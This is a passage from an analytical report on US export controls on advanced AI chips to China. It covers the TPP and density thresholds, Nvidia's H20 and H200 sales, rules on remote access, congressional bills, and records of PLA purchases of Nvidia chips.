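American officials denied any such aim. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in November 2022 that the United States was not seeking to decouple from China, and the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, said the following April that the controls were not meant to stifle China's economic modernisation. Statements by other American politicians have made these denials harder to accept. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November 2026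 rule partly because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". That lead is worth a great deal of money as well as being a military asset.

China is right about whom the rule hurts, but that doesn't mean a narrower rule would have protected American military interests equally well. China resisted American checks on exported computers in the late 1990s, which suggests that a narrower rule would have been hard to enforce.

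### Working out a chip's score

To find a chip's TPP, an engineer takes its speed at each length of number, leaving out any gain from skipping zeros, and multiplies each speed by the length. The highest result counts:

TPP = length in bits × trillions of operations per second

A TPP of 4,800 means 600 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion with 16-bit numbers.

In October 2023 BIS added a second measure:

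Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres

The area includes the small memories built into the processor but not the separate stacks of memory beside it, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A high density usually means a chip has a newer design or comes from a more advanced factory.

Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 8 × 624 = 4,992, and its processor covers 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. The table gives the same calculations for the H100 and for three chips Nvidia made for China.

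| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 |

The A100 exceeded the 2022 limit on processing speed by 4% and exactly met the limit on link speed, so BIS probably set both limits with that chip in mind. But a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits. Nvidia made the A800 and the H800 by slowing the links to 400 gigabytes a second and leaving the speed of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic unchanged. Chinese companies could buy either chip without a licence, although the H800's TPP was more than three times the limit.

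Slower links between chips hindered AI training less than BIS had hoped, because engineers can arrange a training run so that chips exchange less data or exchange it while calculating. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. CSET reports that BIS concluded such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### The 2023 revision

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links, so both the A800 and the H800 needed a licence because of their speed alone. It also wanted to stop buyers from using larger numbers of slower chips. Simply lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 would have caught old data centre chips and ordinary gaming cards, which is probably why BIS added a density threshold. A data centre chip now needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92.

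In the milder tier below that, the exporter notifies BIS at least 25 days before shipping to China. This tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 to 5.92.

The H20 falls outside both groups because its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points too low for the first and its density of 2.9 is too low for the second. Nvidia achieved this by switching off many of the calculating units on a chip of the H100's size. A chip with the H20's TPP must cover at least 740 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2, so a company that designs a chip to avoid both limits this way has to use nearly as much silicon as an H100 takes to get 15% of the speed.

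Neither formula includes memory, however. The H20 reads its memory at about 4 terabytes a second, faster than the H100, and keeps the H100's fast links. Although it is poor for training, the H20 became the next chip in dispute because it is good for running finished models, where reading memory is often the bottleneck.

The revised rule is less strict on chips not designed or marketed for data centres. A powerful gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 falls in the notification tier for China, however high it scores. BIS has to judge from a chip's features and sales material whether it is meant for data centres, a problem CNAS calls partly intractable.

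### Server processors cross the line

The limits were meant for AI chips, but they apply to any chip that reaches them. Nearly every server has a general-purpose processor, or CPU, which runs its ordinary software. CPU makers have been adding circuits that multiply grids of numbers, the main operation in AI, because moving data to a separate AI chip takes time and software that does so is harder to write.

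In a later analysis of more than 900 products, CSET found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors had probably reached the notification tier. Tesla's D1 chip and three processors from Tachyum, a smaller company, might need a full licence.

CPU makers seldom publish a speed in operations per second, so an exporter has to calculate it by multiplying the number of cores (separate processing units on the chip), the operations each core performs per cycle, and the number of cycles per second. BIS had not told companies whether to use a chip's base or boosted speed, and the choice can change which density threshold applies. A processor like Intel's large Xeons, with 64 cores that each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, performs 380 trillion operations a second at a boosted speed of 2.9 billion cycles a second. That gives it a TPP of about 3,040, more than the H20's, and it would need a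 density of at least 1.6 to fall in the notification tier. At its base speed of 1.9 billion cycles a second, its TPP is about 1,990, and it would need a density of at least 3.2.

Makers can get back under the limits by disabling the new circuits in the versions they sell to China. CSET expects them to do that, but thinks Chinese customers may switch to Chinese processors for fear of losing access later. Intel earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2023.

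CPUs would also be harder to control than AI chips. BIS asks chip factories to look closely at any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, because the customer may be trying to have a controlled chip made without a licence. Few CPUs have high-bandwidth memory, so most would not meet these criteria.

The MTOPS limits of the 1990s had the same weakness, and officials had to keep raising them as ordinary computers got faster.

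### Chinese companies outside China

A rule that covers only shipments to China leaves Chinese companies free to buy chips elsewhere. In the 2023 revision, BIS extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. It also required a licence for shipments to any country if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to CSET, BIS would probably refuse an application to send H100s to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but approve one for a French cloud company's subsidiary there, and it would consider an application for a Tencent subsidiary in Germany on its merits.

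In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the much broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Close partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan would have had nearly free access. Most other countries would each have had a quota of about 790 million TPP through 2027, enough for some 50,000 H100s. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, small orders would have been exempt up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s.

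The 2022 rule denied chips to a rival, while the AI diffusion framework rationed them among countries that were mostly friendly, partly so that none could pass large numbers on. The framework drew protests from chip companies and American allies. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes. The administration promised a replacement but did not formally repeal the framework for another eighteen months.

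The delay left companies unsure which of the older requirements still applied, because the framework had rewritten some of them. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance on one of them, the requirement for a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary abroad. That requirement had applied since November 2023 and still did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The guidance added no new restriction, though the Chinese commerce ministry's complaint in June was a response to a question about American moves to close "loopholes" in chip controls.

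### Rented chips

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 in Malaysia could still rent one there. CSET pointed this out in 2023 and expected BIS to deal with it within a year, but BIS took three years.

BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, applies to data centres that rent more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total to companies from China and other embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip seller needs a licence only if it knows the chips will be used this way. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. If an operator buys chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones above the limit, it needs a licence for the change. Operators that were already doing so before the rule came out have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

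Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s. DeepSeek needed roughly 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on its H800s, so a customer that rented just under the limit could repeat that run in about five months. It could finish sooner by renting from several unconnected data centres. The limit is low compared with the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were expected to rent abroad in 2026, but it would not prevent every training run. It will also allow fewer chips as they improve, since about 86 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips reach it on their 8-bit speed.

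The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion to China. American companies can still equip their own data centres in these countries if the exporters report the shipments. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal can be disputed, so companies may well challenge them.

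### Controls on the models themselves

Export controls can also apply to a finished AI model. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file that can be copied. The diffusion framework would have been the first rule to require licences for the weights of the most advanced models that companies keep private. It would also have warned cloud companies against training such a model for a customer based outside the favoured countries. Both provisions were dropped with the rest of the framework.

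The Commerce Department has also used export controls to control models. On 12 June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A presidential order that month had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release and had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the article concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

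This worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents, so it could switch off access for every customer. Nobody could cut off access to a model that users had already downloaded. Controls on models, like controls on chips, are strongest while one company still holds what the government wants to restrict.

### Chips that report where they are

All these rules rely on what sellers and buyers tell the government. For example, according to BIS, the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China requires applicants to list remote users in China and seven other places and to screen out forbidden users. It also requires a laboratory to test each shipment before it leaves the United States. None of these requirements lets officials see what happens to a chip after it ships.

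The simplest proposal, in CNAS's submission, is for BIS to keep a register of who holds each controlled chip and to inspect some of the chips at random. Sampling would work well against large frauds. If a buyer of many thousands of chips has resold a tenth of them, an inspector who asks to see 29 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the buyer has resold one in a hundred, the inspector needs to ask for about 300 for the same chance.

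Other researchers, and some members of Congress, want the chip to help prove where it is. A trusted server would send the chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and send back. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Southern China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in southern China would take at least 20 milliseconds over fibre. A faster reply shows that the chip is nearer, but a slower one proves little because a busy network also causes delays.

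The method fails if a thief extracts the secret key and answers from somewhere else. It also can't find a chip that a smuggler has disconnected from the internet, though the missing replies would at least show which chips to look for. A designer could address this by making each chip stop working unless it regularly received a new permit. Foreign buyers would then depend on the American government's continued goodwill, and anyone who stole the key for signing permits might be able to halt data centres around the world or keep smuggled chips running. Customers who fear these risks could buy from Huawei instead.

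Even perfect location tracking would not detect remote access, because a customer in Shenzhen can use a chip in Malaysia without moving it. Controlling use would require the chip to report its work. It could plausibly record how many other chips it was connected to and how long a job ran, which would help to identify large training runs, though an operator might still disguise one by splitting it into smaller jobs. The purpose of the work is harder to detect because civilian and military models require much the same multiplications. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to see the model or its data, which companies guard as trade secrets and armed forces would not show.

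## The dispute over selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the American export limits of October 2023, and for more than a year it sold the chip to Chinese companies without a licence. The American government stopped the sales in April 2025, allowed them again that July, and in December agreed to let China buy the much faster H200 too. Few chips arrived after that, largely because the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying them. Nvidia had stopped shipping by November 2026, and in December Congress was preparing to ban sales of its newer chips.

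Both sides of the American dispute want the United States to stay ahead in AI. They disagree about whether selling China good chips keeps it dependent or helps it catch up.

### Why a slow chip can be good at inference

When a company trains a model, each chip processes thousands of words at once, so every number it fetches from memory takes part in thousands of calculations. The chip's arithmetic speed therefore limits how fast it can train the model. The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so a company would need nearly seven of them to replace one H100.

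A finished model writes one word at a time, and for each word the chip has to read the whole model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads that in 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes only about half a millisecond. The H20's weak arithmetic therefore hardly matters, and its faster memory lets it write up to 57 words a second, compared with 48 for the H100. That is about 20% faster, which matches the figure that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives for inference.

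The H20's advantage disappears if one chip serves many people at once, because the chip can then use each number it reads from memory for all of them. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. But the chip must also store intermediate results for every user's text, and long texts often fill the memory before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80.

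Inference mattered less to AI developers when BIS wrote its first chip limits. IFP argued in April 2025 that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had changed this, because they write out long workings before they answer. Inference has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Producing those attempts is inference, and so is using one model to write training text for another. A company with many H20s can do this work on them and keep its faster chips for adjusting the model.

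IFP therefore proposed that BIS limit memory speed as well.

### The H20 and the 15% share

China already had about a million H20s by then. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million for more than $16 billion, and IFP thought the order was probably illegal even under the existing rules. About 2,700 H20s are enough to build a supercomputer as defined by the 2022 rule, so the three companies would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 separate data centres to stay within the law.

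Shortly after IFP published this analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the government had applied the supercomputer restrictions to the H20. Nvidia now needed a licence for every H20 sale to China, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

The administration changed its mind in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sold to China under licence. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the American constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging for licence applications. It also made little sense as a security measure, because a payment to the Treasury would not make H20s in China safer if they were dangerous, and Nvidia should not have needed a licence if they were harmless.

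The US government collected very little, if anything. At the end of July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia said did not exist, and Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the chip. H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift, a software company that summarises earnings calls, and a 15% share of that is $7.5 million. At about $12,000 a chip, the price implied by the earlier order, Nvidia sold roughly 4,000 chips. Its total revenue for the quarter was $57 billion, according to NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

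### The H200 goes to Hong Kong

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, with a capacity of 141 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. Its TPP is more than three times the level at which a full licence is required. President Trump therefore opened a much larger gap in the controls than the H20 had when he said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200.

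The January 2026 rule required Nvidia to show that its buyers were civilian, that American customers had enough chips, and that production for China would not take factory capacity from American orders. It also capped Nvidia's total shipments to China at half of what the company sold for use in the United States.

The government also raised its share to 25%, and this time collected it as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brought them into the United States, paid the tariff and sent them on to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes this route as a loophole that infuriated people who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power. The advantage for the administration was that the charge was a tax on imports, which the constitution allows.

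Feith told the Senate that China had received no H200s by April. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July, although Washington had approved more buyers. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after the Chinese government began issuing its own import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. They could go to Hong Kong, but *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) points out that Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run them.

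Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Washington had approved ten buyers, that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter the mainland.

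Nobody has published the number of chips sold. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for 96,000 chips, slightly more than the estimated number of H100-equivalents in Huawei's big data centre at Horinger. By the median estimate, smugglers had already brought in nearly seven times as much computing power as those 96,000 chips would provide by the end of 2025. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $15 billion at the same price, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as licensed sales in that quarter.

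### Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's

Huawei's Ascend 910C is much faster than the H20 at arithmetic but slower at inference, where its reported speed is about 60% of an H100's, according to IFP. The table sets an H100 at 1. The H200's inference figure is a simple estimate from its memory speed.

| Chip | Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | about 0.6 |
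| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | about 1.4 |

A Chinese company could reasonably want both the H20, for running models, and the 910C, for training them. The H200 outperforms the 910C at everything, which is why the H200 decision worried opponents more and why the sellers could expect Chinese companies to want the chip.

Nvidia's newest chips are further ahead. Feith estimates that they are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith also says that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which went on sale in early 2026, still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

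The difference in volume is even larger. Nvidia shipped about 22 times as much computing power as Huawei in the last quarter of 2025. Feith cites an IFP estimate for 2026 of 6.89 million chips from American companies and 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300.

Some of Huawei's past output relied on foreign-made parts. Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, from TSMC, in violation of American rules. IFP thinks that with these and its stock of foreign memory, Huawei could make about a million 910Cs. Huawei had time to build up that stock because news of the American memory controls leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024. So a rise in Huawei's shipments is only partial evidence that Chinese factories are catching up.

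### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has made the best-known case for selling. Developers write AI programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software tools, and moving a large system to another company's chips takes a lot of work. The argument is that as long as Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, they have little reason to improve the alternatives, and the American government can threaten to cut them off. If they move to Huawei, their engineers will find and fix the faults in its software, and Huawei will have a better product to sell in other countries. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said more bluntly in July 2025 that the administration wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

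The sellers' second argument is that sales to China would in effect fund American research. Huang estimated in November 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia. The company keeps about 75% of its revenue after the cost of making its chips, so sales on that scale would bring in about $37 billion, slightly more than it currently spends on research, sales and administration combined.

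So far Nvidia has been able to pay for any research it thinks worthwhile without relying on Chinese sales. It reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, up 106% in a year, and a profit of $54 billion. Its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data centre chips in China. Revenue in that quarter was up 103% on a year earlier, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), which implies about $116 billion. Chinese sales were 2% of that. The argument that Nvidia needs Chinese revenue to fund research would be much stronger if demand elsewhere fell.

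The dependence argument is harder to test. In the short run Huawei can't make enough chips for the Chinese market, so it would probably sell all of them even if Nvidia sold H200s there, and Nvidia's sales would do little to reduce its output. Over several years, though, H200 sales might well affect how many engineers work on Huawei's software and how much money investors put into Chinese factories. A year of very low sales is too short to show whether they do.

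Feith rejects the idea that controls cause self-reliance. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail, where the United States had no comparable controls, and it is struggling in advanced chips, which the United States does control. He concludes that weaker controls would "subsidize" the Chinese effort. The comparison is not decisive, because advanced chips are also much harder to make than solar panels. But it does show that access to foreign goods has rarely stopped China from building its own industry, which weakens the argument that selling it chips would keep it dependent on them.

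Supporters of the sales also have to assume that China will accept dependence, but open talk of addicting China to American chips gives it a good reason to look for other suppliers.

### The case against selling

Opponents say that any chip sold to China frees capacity for military use. Suppose Alibaba buys 10,000 H200s to run its online shops. It then needs fewer Huawei chips, so the armed forces can have more of them. Checking that Alibaba is a civilian company and never lends the H200s to anyone doesn't prevent this. Economists would call such interchangeable chips fungible.

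Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, argued in an NPR interview that advanced American chips in China could threaten American military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*).

The substitution argument is sound economics, but its military importance depends on how many chips the PLA wants. Huawei was shipping 132,000 H100-equivalents a quarter in late 2025. If the PLA needs a few thousand, the government can give it first claim on Huawei's chips, and extra H200s would go to the lowest-priority buyer, probably an internet company. If the PLA wants hundreds of thousands, it competes with industry for chips, and every imported chip helps it. The effect on Chinese AI as a whole is more certain. If all ten approved companies had bought their 100,000 H200s each, China would have gained a million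 H100-equivalents, about half of what it was thought to have at the end of 2025 and nearly two years of Huawei's output at its late-2025 rate.

Feith's main objection is this wider effect. Chinese companies with more chips would train better models and build cloud services that compete with American ones abroad, so a high American share of the Chinese chip market could reduce the American share of the world's AI business.

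Opponents also argue that sales to China leave fewer chips for American customers. TSMC can make only a limited number of advanced chips, and demand for Nvidia's exceeds supply. IFP said the capacity used for H20 orders could instead make better chips for buyers in the United States and allied countries. If this is right, it also undermines the sellers' claim about revenue, because a sale in China replaces a sale elsewhere. However, older and newer chips don't use exactly the same factory lines, so making 1,000 fewer H200s would not necessarily mean 1,000 more of the latest model.

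Neither side's predictions have proved very accurate. Few H200s reached mainland China before autumn 2026, so they can't have contributed much to the Chinese models that were by then only months behind the American ones. Refusing licences clearly didn't stop Chinese developers, but nobody knows how good their models would have been with another million chips.

### Does scarcity make engineers better?

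John Villasenor, an engineer and public policy scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued for the Brookings Institution in early 2025 that export controls can backfire by pushing Chinese engineers to do more with less. His example was DeepSeek, which trained its models cheaply. Engineers who can't buy more chips have to find better methods, which they can keep using when they get more chips.

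The reply is that DeepSeek had some access to American chips. It trained V3 on H800s, which were on legal sale for about seven months. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. Efficient methods also spread. DeepSeek published many of its own, and a company with five times as many chips can use them on all of its chips.

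American companies also have a reason to save compute, because it is one of their largest costs. Villasenor's argument holds only if scarcity produces better ideas than cost-cutting alone would have, which is difficult to show from one company. The argument is more convincing as a warning about the limits of export controls. If shortage makes engineers even somewhat more inventive, halving a country's chips does less damage than one would expect.

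### China's reasons for not buying

China's government treats dependence on American chips as the greater danger, and it has good evidence from the past two years. Washington blocked the H20, released it, asked for a share of the revenue, offered the more powerful H200 and then moved to legislate. A Chinese company that had planned its data centres around any one of these decisions would have had to revise those plans within months. Import limits also guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers while their products are still worse than American ones.

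The delay deprives China of a lot of computing power. The 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong equal more than a year of Huawei's output at its late-2025 rate, and they would add about 30% to China's estimated stock at the end of that year. Chinese companies want them because demand for AI computing is growing. Feith also suggests less principled reasons for the delay: some officials may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, and some companies may already have been getting better chips through smuggling or rental. The decision to let each large company have about 10,000 chips looks like a compromise between industry's needs and the wish to protect Huawei.

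It is too early to know whether the limits are working. James reports that Chinese chips dominate the Chinese market, but Nvidia was barely allowed to compete there, so this is weak evidence that customers would choose them over Nvidia's. It would be better evidence if Chinese companies kept buying Ascends when H200s were freely available.

China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some for models, agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreign customers could still use one through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would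 remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

The draft makes it harder for China to object to export controls in principle, though it is narrower than the American rules. The United States now restricts remote access to chips, but the draft does not restrict remote access to models. This suits China, whose AI companies want foreign users. The exemption for open releases protects another of China's strengths, the free models that developers around the world download.

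### The bills in Congress

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones in buying advanced chips. It passed the Senate, but Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to keep it out of that year's defence bill. The January 2026 rule adopted its main idea. Banks then proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which entered the Senate's version of the next defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). China's government objected that the act and two related bills threatened global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

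Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Their position weakened in the autumn. Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls. He was chief executive again by 3 December, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Bipartisan criticism of Huang and Nvidia's compliance helped advance the bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

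On the day of the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill, the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching a measure is one of the surest ways to get it enacted. The 8 December text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers submarines, water projects and forests.

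The Overwatch Act would ban exports of the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Less advanced chips such as the H200 would need a separate licence for each export. Before granting one, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply, take up scarce factory capacity, break existing controls on users or help anyone gain unauthorised remote access (WBIW, *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA*, 2026). Congress would also have 30 days to block a licence (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

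Much of this is already policy. President Trump has repeatedly said that China can't have Blackwells, and the January rule already requires information about American supply. The main change is that Trump couldn't offer Blackwells in a trade deal during those 18 months without going back to Congress. The Commerce Department would still control H200 sales, so a later administration could resume them if it was willing to sign the certificates and China was willing to buy.

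The other two bills deal with ways around a ban. The Chip Security Act would make exporters track the location of advanced chips or monitor their stock. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to adopt similar controls. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Feith thinks such equipment may be the most important export control issue, because selling China a machine, unlike selling it a finished chip, lets it keep adding computing power for years.

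## Chinese military purchases of American AI chips

Units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, advertise many of their purchases on public websites, and hundreds of these notices are for Nvidia chips. American rules banned the sales, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* points out that buying and using the chips was legal in China. The units therefore had no legal reason to hide what they wanted. The notices are good evidence that the PLA wants American AI chips, but weaker evidence of how many it has.

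### Five hundred requests

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, has made the largest study of these notices. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analyses more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular AI chip. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the counts for four Nvidia models.

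| Chip | Start of the American ban on sales to China | Records naming the chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 177 |
| H100 | October 2022 | 58 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 70 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 17 |

The A100 went on sale in 2020, so some of its records probably predate the ban. The H100 reached customers only in autumn 2022, as the ban took effect, so nearly all the requests for it must have come afterwards. WireScreen dates the 70 A800 records to the year or so when ordinary Chinese companies could buy that chip without a licence. Requests for the H100 and H800 continued after the October 2023 rule. These figures count documents, each of which may cover a single chip or a whole cluster.

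The buyers come from nearly every branch of the PLA. The largest buyer among the service branches is the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Other buyers include units that plan war games and simulate nuclear explosions, though they may have wanted the chips for other work.

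A few purchase notices state what the chips are for. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100s and required them to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Computers usually store passwords in scrambled form, and hashcat scrambles one guess after another until the result matches the stored version. Costello thinks the unit most likely wanted to break into protected accounts. Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s together with security equipment from Cisco and other American companies, a combination that would suit a test range for practising attacks.

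The largest contract in the study is for a cluster of 474 linked computers. NUDT, the military university that built the Tianhe supercomputers, awarded it to the distributor Digital China for 396 million yuan, about $55 million.

China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, has been on an American export blacklist since 1997. A Wall Street Journal review found that it had still acquired Intel and Nvidia chips from Chinese resellers at least a dozen times since 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*. The Journal also found at least 34 of the laboratory's papers that mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts linked at least seven of those papers to maintaining the nuclear stockpile.

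### What a purchase record proves

A military unit publishes a tender describing what it wants and inviting bids, then names the winning supplier. The records in WireScreen's study don't cover delivery or payment, which come later. They show that PLA units wanted the chips and that suppliers agreed to provide them.

Costello told the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military. His claim is stronger than the records support. In 2022, for example, a company called Sitonholy won a 780,000-yuan contract to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong, but The Wire China, a news magazine, found no record of whether it delivered them. The US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA, so officials evidently believed it had delivered some goods, though not necessarily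 these accelerators.

Contract awards are still stronger evidence of a purchase than requests are. Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before naming that supplier the winner, according to Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

Patents and research papers fill part of the gap, because engineers often describe the equipment they used. In October 2025 a Reuters review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records found that academics at NUDT and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the defence industry, had filed 35 patent applications mentioning A100s over two years. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force's engineering university applied to patent a system for finding targets in overhead images, and stated that it had trained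 the model on A100s.

A patent of this kind is evidence that somebody used the chip, but the chip could have arrived legally before October 2022. A tender has a date but doesn't show that any chips arrived. Together they make it very likely that the PLA uses some A100s and fairly likely that some arrived after the ban, but they don't show how many.

### Universities

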